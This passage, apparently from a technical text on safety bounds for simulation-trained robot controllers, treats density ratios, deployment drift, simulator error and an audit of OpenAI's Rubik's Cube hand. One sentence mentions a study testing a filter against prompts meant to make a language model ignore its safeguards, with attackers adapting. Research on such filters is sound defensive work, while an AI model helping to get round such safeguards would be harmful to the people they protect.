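The confidence in the final claim is 1−β−δ, since either the tests or the logs may be misleading. A test campaign with β = 10⁻⁶ and logs with δ = 0.05 therefore support the claim with about 95% confidence, and most of the risk of error comes from the logs.

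### Logged conditions compared with direct trials

Conditions outside the tested range need slack. If all n independent logs lie inside the range, the formula for clean test runs also bounds the share η outside it. At 95% confidence, it gives roughly

η ≤ 3/n.

Showing η ≤ 0.001 takes 3,000 logs, but that bound equals the whole target τ = 0.001 and leaves no allowance for violations inside the range. With 6,000 logs, the bound on η falls to 0.0005. That leaves 0.0005 for violations inside the range, so the simulated tests must establish ε = 0.0005/c.

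The same formula applies to flight outcomes. If the drone makes 3,000 real flights at the site without a violation, Q(E) is at most 0.001 at 95% confidence. This needs no simulator, density ratio or assumption about cells, and it takes half as many flights as there were logs in the previous calculation. An operator who can make 3,000 supervised flights with the finished controller should do so instead of using the ratio.

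The ratio argument is therefore worth making only where the engineers can observe conditions more cheaply or earlier than outcomes. A weather station may have recorded the wind at the site for years before the first drone arrives. A motor factory measures every unit on a test bench, and a courier weighs every parcel. These records also remain useful when the controller changes. Testing twenty software updates a year directly would take 60,000 flights, but the engineers can instead combine the same records with a new simulated campaign for each update.

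In the formula η ≤ 3/n, n is the number of independent observations. Ten years of hourly wind data contain 87,600 readings, but if a spell of weather lasts about four days, they amount to only about 900 independent spells, and the bound on η is 0.0033. Records from separate sources also do not show how the quantities vary together. Engineers can still bound the slack, because the probability that at least one quantity leaves its range is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. But the density ratio depends on correlations, so they need joint logs to bound it. For some parameters, such as the drag of a drone with a bulky parcel, there may be no record at all.

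### Enforcing the ratio with operating limits

An operator can make part of the assumption true by restricting when it flies. Suppose it cancels every flight whose conditions lie outside a region R, for example when the wind exceeds 12 metres per second. The slack for conditions outside R then only has to cover flights on which the measurement was wrong or the wind rose after take-off.

The remaining flights then have density q/Q(R) inside R, so a ratio of c becomes c/Q(R). Cancelling a fifth of the flights raises the ratio by 25%. If only one requested flight in fifty is within the limits, the ratio rises fiftyfold. The operator can still claim that at most a share cε of requested flights end in a violation, because a cancelled flight cannot end in one. For flights that take place, the bound is cε/Q(R).

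Limiting the range of conditions does not limit the density within that range. For example, a sheltered site where the wind is always close to 5 metres per second satisfies the 12-metre rule but still has a large ratio. To enforce a chosen c, the operator would have to cancel flights at random where conditions are too common. It would keep a flight under condition θ with probability c·p(θ)/q(θ) whenever that is below 1, and keep all other flights. The kept flights have density min(q, cp)/(1−η), where η is the slack for c, so their ratio is at most c/(1−η) and they need no slack. The operator cancels a share η of its flights.

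At a site that is uniform over half of each of the ten ranges, this does not help. Lowering c from 1,024 to 512 cancels half of the flights at random, so the remaining flights have the same distribution as before, and their ratio is still 512/0.5 = 1,024.

Adding variation can work where cancelling cannot. If each site keeps its own drones, one site may receive a whole batch with nearly identical motors. If the operator instead rotates drones among all sites, the motor strengths at each site follow the fleet's distribution, which has a lower peak than that of a single batch.

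### Deployments that drift

Logs describe past flights. If the weather or the parcels change but each month's density stays below cp, the bound cε holds every month. The engineers can also cover a limited change by adding its size in total variation to the bound, as described earlier.

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) measures drift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Its scenario-type guarantee gains a term that depends on the permitted drift divided by R, the size of deviation from the samples that the design tolerates. Markov's inequality explains a term of this form, because if conditions move by μ on average, at most a share μ/R of them move farther than R. Suppose the drone tolerates any shift of up to a tenth of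 a parameter's range. Keeping the term at 0.001 then requires an average shift of at most one ten-thousandth of the range.

Operators can review new logs regularly, but each review adds another chance of error. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses the same problem for controllers approved one after another over years. Its basic schedule gives the k-th check a share 1/(k(k+1)) of the total error probability, and these shares add up to 1 over an endless sequence. With a total of 0.05, the twelfth monthly review is allowed an error probability of 0.00032. If all n new logs lie inside the range, that review shows only η ≤ 8/n, instead of the 3/n that a single review using the full 0.05 would give. A review also cannot protect the flights that revealed a change, because they have already taken place.

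### Deployments that react to the controller

A new controller can change Q. If it copes better with gusts, dispatchers may send the drone out in stronger winds, which would then be more common in deployment than in the old controller's logs.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study designs whose sampling distribution depends on the decision in force. Suppose that decision x is in use and that the engineers compute a new decision y from conditions sampled under x. The scenario theorem bounds the violation probability of y under the old conditions by ε. Zhu and Han assume that the probability of satisfying the requirement, for any fixed decision, changes by at most L per unit of change in the decision in force. After the switch, the violation probability is therefore at most

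ε + L·‖y − x‖.

Their method samples new conditions after each deployment and solves the design problem again. If the reaction is weak enough, the decisions converge to one that is optimal under the conditions it creates. They demonstrate this on a filter against prompts meant to make a language model ignore its safeguards, where attackers adapt to the filter.

An adversary who looks for failures is the worst case for the density ratio q/p, because the attacks concentrate on the violation set, where the ratio has no natural upper bound. Dispatchers are easier to manage, because a written wind limit that applies to every controller version keeps flights inside the tested range, although they can still send out more flights just below the limit.

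### Errors in the simulator

As noted earlier, the density ratio does not correct a simulator's errors, so it transfers only the simulated violation set. Let E_sim be the conditions under which the simulated drone violates the requirement, and E_real those under which the real one does. Then

Q(E_real) ≤ c·P(E_sim) + η + Q(E_real outside E_sim).

The last term is the share of flights that are safe in simulation and unsafe in reality.

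The decision problem from *SPiDR* mentioned earlier shows how this term arises. A robot starts in one state and moves to s₁ or s₂, where it stays forever. In s₁ it receives a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every step, and in s₂ it receives neither. In every simulator, action a₁ leads to s₁ with probability 1/2 + h, and action a₂ leads there with probability 1/2. In reality, both probabilities are higher by h. The safety budget allows the robot to reach s₁ with probability at most 1/2 + h.

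Training for reward selects a₁, which just meets the budget in simulation. In reality a₁ leads to s₁ with probability 1/2 + 2h and exceeds the budget, so a₂ is the only safe choice. The construction works for every positive h up to 1/4. The paper attributes the violation partly to averaging over simulators, but the simulators here are all identical, so the mismatch alone causes it. Because a₁ exceeds the budget by only h, a safety margin of h during training would prevent the violation.

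*SPiDR* uses a margin of this kind as its remedy. It proves a lemma that the real cost exceeds the average simulated cost by at most γL/(1−γ) times the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps, and L limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99·L, so small errors per step can add up to a large one. *SPiDR* adds a worst-case version of this term to the cost during training, and proves that a controller that keeps the increased cost within the budget also keeps the real cost within it.

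Computing the distance to the real system requires real data, so the algorithm substitutes λ times the variance among the next states that several randomized simulators predict. An appendix justifies this by assuming, among other things, that the real dynamics are close to the mixture of all the simulators, and its bound includes a term for the remaining mismatch. The variance cannot reveal an error that all the simulators share, such as omitting the same aerodynamic effect, because their predictions may agree closely even when they are wrong.

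For a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, both *SPiDR* and plain domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation, but only *SPiDR* met it on the real machines. *SPiDR* also met the limit in all six simulated tasks in which the test simulator differed from the training ones, while plain randomization failed in all six. In the simulated race-car task, widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not prevent plain randomization from violating the limit. The training simulator for that task lacked the tire forces and detailed motor dynamics of the test simulator, and varying the throttle does not supply them.

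These results do not bound the probability of a rare violation. Each controller was tested in five trials on the car or ten on the legged robot, and even ten trials without a violation are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a violation probability of up to 26%. λ started at a large value and was lowered on the real machine until the cost approached the budget, so the safety of the first trial depends on an expert's judgement of what is large enough. Tangri and Calliess object that the guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify a particular controller in the environment where it will operate.

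### Measuring the simulator's error with real data

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses data to bound the difference between the expected next state in the simulator and in reality, as a function of the current state and input. It bounds each component of the state separately and adds the error probabilities.

For a whole flight, the engineers could compare real and simulated outcomes. Suppose they replay n real flights in the simulator under the logged conditions, and the simulated distance to the nearest building never exceeds the real one by more than half a metre. At 95% confidence, larger overestimates then affect at most 3/n of flights. If the simulated tests also count every margin below half a metre as a violation, adding 3/n to the bound covers the simulator's error. But the engineers need 3,000 real flights to bring 3/n down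 to 0.001. If the finished controller made those flights without a violation, the flights establish Q(E_real) ≤ 0.001 at the same confidence without the simulator.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators only to choose bets on the outcomes of real trials. As in the betting argument for weighted tests, the gains from these bets are the evidence. A poor simulator leads to worse bets and wider intervals, but the guarantee remains valid. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, their intervals for average performance were about half as wide as those of existing methods.

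The simulators' advantage disappears when violations are very rare. However good the simulators are, a clean trial multiplies the capital bet against a violation probability of 0.001 by at most 1/(1 − 0.001). Reaching 95% confidence requires a capital of 20, which takes 2,995 clean trials, the same number as without a simulator.

Tangri and Calliess's method can approve a new controller before it flies, using logged flights of an older controller already known to be safe. It weights each flight by how much more likely the new controller was to take the same actions than the old one. The weather and physics in the logs are real, so the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the simulator that trained the new controller. Both controllers must choose their actions partly at random, and the weights need a known ceiling, which plays the role of c. If the logs contain no violation, the number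 of flights needed for approval is roughly proportional to the ceiling. A flight's weight is a product over all its steps, so small differences between the controllers compound, as per-step density ratios do. Their example training procedure therefore uses a penalty to keep the new controller close to the old one.

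## Auditing a learned robot controller trained with domain randomization

OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to handle a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand, then ran it on a real hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports the simulator's ranges for four parameters, a measure of how wide its ranges are overall, and the results of trials on the real hand. The system is old, but these figures are enough to work through an audit.

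A separate program computes the moves, and the hand performs them one at a time. Each move either flips the whole cube to bring another face to the top or turns the top face by 90 degrees. A run ends when the hand completes 50 moves, drops the cube or takes too long on a move. In this audit, a violation is any run that ends before the hand completes 50 moves.

### The ranges and an assumed deployment

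The simulator draws each of the four parameters uniformly and keeps its value for the whole run. The table gives the ranges at the end of training. The deployment column describes an assumed setting in which laboratories around the world use copies of the hand with one model of cube, whose size and mass the engineers have measured, and the control computer keeps time to within a millisecond.

| Parameter (drawn once per run) | Range in simulation | Assumed deployment, uniform | c_j | ln c_j |
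|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 6.00 to 14.0 m/s² | 9.78 to 9.83 m/s² | 160 | 5.08 |
| Cube mass | 36 to 158 g | within 1 g of the measured mass | 61 | 4.11 |
| Time between commands | 0.05 to 0.13 s | within 1 ms of 0.08 s | 40 | 3.69 |
| Cube size | 49 to 66 mm | within 0.25 mm of the measured size | 34 | 3.53 |
| All four | | | about 13 million | 16.4 |

The simulator also randomizes other quantities, such as friction, delays and slack in the motors. Leaving them out cannot increase the ratio, so c is at least 13 million for the full set.

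Sensor noise needs separate treatment because part of it changes within a run. The simulator adds one error that stays fixed for the run and another that it redraws at every step, 12.5 times per second. Fifty moves at about four seconds each take about 2,500 steps. Suppose half of the possible noise values are 1% more common on the real hand than in simulation, and the other half are 1% less common. The largest ratio of real to simulated probability for a run is then 1.01^2,500, or about 6 × 10¹⁰.

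Slack removes nearly all of this factor. With c = 10 for the noise, η is below 10⁻⁵ if the real errors are independent from step to step and have nearly the same spread as the simulated ones. An engineer should check the spread first, because the vision network that locates the cube had an average position error of 2.6 mm on simulated images and 6.5 mm on real ones.

For one hand and one cube in one laboratory, gravity, mass and size are constants, so c is infinite.

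### The bound and the verdict

Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials to study how the controller adapts during a run. If we generously assume that these were clean tests drawn from the final ranges, they would give ε ≈ 0.0014 at β = 10⁻⁶. But N/c is only 0.00075, so the chance that even one test took place under the assumed conditions is less than one in a thousand. The transferred bound cε is about 18,000, so the broad simulation gives no assurance for this deployment.

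Real tests of such a controller would also include failures. On the easier task of turning a plain block, the best controller averaged 46.7 successes out of 50 in 500 simulated runs. The average shortfall was therefore 3.3 successes, and no run can fall short by more than 50, so at least 3.3/50, or 6.6%, of those runs ended early. If P(E) is 0.066, the transferred bound is vacuous for any c above about 15.

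Gravity contributes most to ln c, even though its value is well known. Training may need a broad range of gravity, but a separate test campaign can draw gravity from its real range, which lowers c to about 83,000. Drawing the time between commands from its real range as well lowers c to about 2,100. Doing the same for mass, so that only cube size stays broad, lowers c to 34, and 10,000 clean runs would then give a bound of 0.047.

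### Why the training runs do not count as tests

Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, or about two billion runs of 200 seconds each. If all of those runs had come from the final ranges, about 155 would fall within the assumed tolerances. Two billion clean, independent tests of the final controller would give a bound of about 0.09, far below 18,000.

However, the network's weights changed throughout training, so nearly all of those runs tested a different controller from the final one. A drop in the first month, or the lack of one, is evidence about the network at that time. Training also adjusted the weights to do well on these runs, so counting them as tests repeats the earlier mistake of retesting a repaired controller under the same conditions.

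The runs also came from a changing distribution rather than a single P. The training method, automatic domain randomization (ADR), starts from a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. It repeatedly fixes one parameter at one end of its range, draws the others at random, and measures average performance. It moves that end outward if the average is above an upper threshold and inward if it is below a lower one. Early runs therefore came from much narrower ranges, and many runs had a parameter exactly at its limit, which has probability zero under the final uniform distribution. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) say that the original implementation spent about half of its training time at the limits.

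After training, the engineers can freeze the network and the ranges, then draw new runs. Because both are fixed before the new draws, it does not matter that the ranges grew in response to the controller's performance.

### Broader ranges, a larger ratio and better transfer

Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the ranges by their entropy per parameter. For m parameters with uniform ranges of widths L₁, …, L_m, it is

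H_P = (ln L₁ + … + ln L_m)/m.

If H_Q is the same quantity for a deployment that is uniform over a smaller box, then

ln c = m · (H_P − H_Q).

Widening the ranges enough to raise their entropy by ΔH therefore multiplies c by e^(m·ΔH). We can calculate this growth without knowing H_Q, as long as both the old and the new ranges contain the deployment conditions.

The next table compares four controllers, each with ten runs on the real hand. The success counts include both flips and rotations. The growth in c is relative to the first row, and the values m = 10 and m = 100 are only illustrations.

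| Controller | Entropy per parameter | Growth in c, m = 10 | Growth in c, m = 100 | Mean successes out of 50 | Full solves in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | −0.569 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| ADR | −0.084 | 130 | 10²¹ | 3.8 | 0 |
| ADR (XL) | 0.467 | 32,000 | 10⁴⁵ | 17.8 | 1 |
| ADR (XXL) | 0.479 | 36,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 26.8 | 2 |

Akkaya and colleagues found the entropy in the first row by letting the ranges adapt to the finished controller until they stopped changing. That entropy is an upper limit, so the real growth in c may be larger.

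The controllers with the loosest bounds performed best on the real hand. This is possible because c depends only on the distributions, so it doesn't reflect how training on broader ranges changes the controller and therefore its violation set.

Widening the ranges can also improve the bound. If the real hand lies outside the hand-chosen range in even one parameter, c is infinite, and a wider range that includes the hand makes it finite. This may have happened here, since Akkaya and colleagues say the hand-chosen ranges failed because nobody had retuned them after changes to the hardware.

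The controllers differed in training time and computing scale as well as in breadth of randomization. The first two trained for about two weeks at a quarter of the usual computing scale, and the last two trained for months at a larger scale. The randomization ranges barely changed from XL to XXL, while the mean number of successes rose from 17.8 to 26.8. With standard errors of 4.2 and 4.9, that rise could be due to chance.

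The four controllers in the table read the angles of the cube's faces from sensors inside the cube. When a camera-based network supplied the angles instead, with the randomization ranges unchanged, the XXL controller's average fell to 12.8 successes and it did not complete a full solve.

Solving the scramble in two of ten runs was a striking result in robotics, but it is far from enough to support a safety claim. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of failing to solve that scramble is 44% to 97%.

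### Widening the ranges until performance falls

DORAEMON, a method by Tiboni and colleagues, widens the sampling distribution by maximizing its entropy while keeping the controller's probability of success at or above a chosen level α. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence restricts how much each update can change the distribution.

The method predicts the success rate under the next distribution by applying importance sampling to the latest training runs, so it needs no extra runs. Tiboni and colleagues warn that this estimate can be too high. If the controller's success rate then falls below α, a backup step searches for the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate. The team used the method to train a seven-joint arm that pushed a real box of unknown weight and balance.

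This way of choosing P is about as unfavourable as possible for the density-ratio bound. Training widens P until the success rate falls to α or the ranges reach their permitted limits. In the first case, P(E) ends up near 1−α, while c has grown as far as training allows. With α = 0.9, the bound is vacuous once c reaches 10. The method's Beta distributions can increase c further, because their density may fall to zero at the ends of a range. The ratio is then very large or infinite for a site with conditions near those ends.

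The method can still be a good way to train. Tiboni and colleagues note that a lower α can even produce a controller that works across more of the full range, because it trains on more varied conditions. A controller that succeeds in 90% of a very broad range may almost always succeed at an ordinary site, but the engineers need separate tests under that site's conditions to show this.

### What the theory of randomized training bounds

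*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* bounds the lost reward, which it calls the sim-to-real gap. The bounds mentioned earlier for a list of M simulators assume that training finds the controller with the highest average reward over the list.

The main step of the proof uses the same arithmetic as the density ratio. Suppose some controller loses at most C on each of the M simulators in the list. The trained controller has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss is negative, so its loss on the one simulator that matches reality is at most M·C, where the factor M is the ratio c.

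The remaining task is to find a controller with a small C, and giving the controller memory can help. A controller that reacts only to the current state cannot identify the simulator, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Let T be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and let R be a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. With memory, the gap is at most of order

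R · √(M³ · T · ln(MT)).

The paper also proves that for any controller there are lists on which the gap is at least of order √(R·M·T). So in general no controller can avoid growth with the square root of T, though the loss per step still goes to zero as runs get longer.

With M = 20, R = 10 and a constant factor of 1, the upper bound exceeds T, the most any controller could lose, until T reaches about 16 million steps. At 12.5 steps per second, the hand would need about two weeks of continuous operation to take that many steps.

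A small gap in reward does not imply a small violation probability. In OpenAI's training, the controller earned 5 points for each completed move and lost 20 for dropping the cube, so four extra moves made up for a drop. A controller could therefore match the best possible average reward and still drop the cube more often than a slower one. Conversely, a controller that never drops the cube can have a large reward gap because it is slow.

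The assumption about R is also a problem for safety because it means that the system can recover from every state, which is untrue of a drone that has crashed. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* proves that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to T, the worst possible rate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible failures, which are usually the ones a violation bound is meant to limit.

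Giving a single point for each run that ends safely does not solve the problem. Lost reward would then equal added violation probability, but the upper bound would be useless because it is far above 1 for any realistic run.

### Fitting the sampling distribution to real data

Offline domain randomization uses logged data from the real system to choose the simulator's parameters before training. *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) compares the offline method's reward gap with that of uniform randomization over M simulators.

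| List of M simulators | Gap with uniform randomization | Gap with a fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Measurably different from one another | M³ · ln(MT) | M² · ln(MT) |
| Possibly very similar | √(M³ · T · ln(MT)) | √(M · T · ln(MT)) |

The table omits constants, including R. Both rows improve by a factor of M because the fitted distribution gives the correct simulator at least some fixed probability α instead of 1/M, so the averaging step loosens the bound by a factor of 1/α instead of M. In the example with M = 20 and R = 10, the bound for similar simulators falls below T after about 26,000 steps, or 35 minutes, with the constants again set to 1.

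The same change would tighten a violation bound. If the engineers test on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution, and the correct simulator has probability 1/2 under that distribution, c is 2 instead of 20. But they would have to know that the correct simulator has that probability. The theorem guarantees this only once there are enough data, and it doesn't give a number that an engineer could check against a log.

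This guarantee rests on the convergence result described earlier, which assumes that the logged transitions are independent samples from a real system that the simulator can reproduce exactly. It also assumes that the simulated transition probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, and that every candidate distribution gives each logged transition a probability density above some fixed positive level. Finally, only a distribution concentrated on the true parameters may reproduce the real transitions. Robot logs rarely satisfy the independence assumption because they consist of consecutive steps. Two parameters with similar effects, such as the mass of a joint and its friction, can violate the last assumption.

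With an additional smoothness condition, Fickinger and colleagues bound the probability that, for at least one candidate distribution, the average log-likelihood of the data is far from its long-run value. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of transitions, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of fitted parameters. How fast the parameter estimates converge depends on how sharply the likelihood distinguishes the true values from others, which the engineers do not know in advance.

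An experiment by Fickinger and colleagues shows how the choice of fit affects c. They estimated four masses in a simulated task in which a robot arm lifts an object, searching within 20% of each true value. An existing method, DROPO, fits a Gaussian to each mass. They added an entropy bonus to stop the fitted spread from shrinking to zero while the mean is still wrong. The bonus reduced the distance between the fitted and true masses from 6.19 to 1.44 kg with data from 20 runs, and from 3.35 to 2.28 kg with 40 runs. They measured errors in the masses and did not test whether a controller transfers.

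Suppose engineers test a controller with the masses drawn uniformly from these search ranges, establish ε = 0.001, and assume that the Gaussians fitted from 20 runs describe a fleet of similar arms.

| Fitted distribution | c inside the ranges | η | Bound on Q(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROPO | 149 | 0.0013 | 0.15 |
| DROPO with entropy bonus | 62 | 0.015 | 0.077 |

The bound is lower for the fit with the bonus because three of its four Gaussians are wider. But the designer chose the size of the bonus, and a larger one would have widened the Gaussians further without making the fleet more varied. An engineer who needs Q for a safety claim therefore has to measure the spread across real arms. Even these moderate ratios come from only four parameters and search ranges centred on the true values, which nobody would know in practice.

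### Why controllers transfer although the bound is vacuous

For the hand, the worst case with c = 13 million occurs only if the violations fill a region that makes up one part in 13 million of the tested ranges and coincides with the real conditions. The training gives no reason to expect this. ADR started at values calibrated on the real hand and widened the ranges only while performance stayed good, so failures are more likely towards the edges. If the violations are unrelated to where the deployment conditions lie, Q(E) is close to P(E) however large c is.

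This argument about the violation set is plausible, but the training procedure does not prove it. ADR checks one limit at a time while drawing the other parameters at random. With m parameters, the box has 2^m corners, and the checks almost never come near any particular corner.

The controller's adaptation during a run is another reason. In the simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at about four seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory mid-run, the time per flip jumped and then fell again. They also trained a small network to predict from the controller's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of a run, but more than 80% were correct within ten seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%.

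An adapting controller can cope with conditions that training rarely produced, as long as it doesn't fail before it has identified them. In the same trials, it was much more likely to fail during the first few flips than later. A slow start barely lowers average reward over a long run, but a drop during the first flip is a violation regardless of what the controller would have learned later.

Randomization also stops a network from relying on details that exist only in the simulator. It raised the vision network's average error in the cube's orientation from 4° to 6.5° on simulated images but reduced it from 129° to 7.8° on real ones.

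Success in simulation did not reliably carry over to the real hand, though. Akkaya and colleagues tested seven controllers on the real hand with the block. The controllers averaged between 21 and 47 successes out of 50 in simulation, but four of the seven averaged four or fewer on the real hand. Two controllers with the same training time averaged 42.5 and 40.5 in simulation but 2.7 and 13.3 on the real hand. An engineer could not have predicted this difference from the simulated scores. The trials are evidence about the particular controllers tested.

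Even that evidence depends on the hardware. One of the seven controllers came from an earlier OpenAI project, where it averaged 18.8 successes. The team then extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight. On the modified hand, the same network averaged 4.0 successes.
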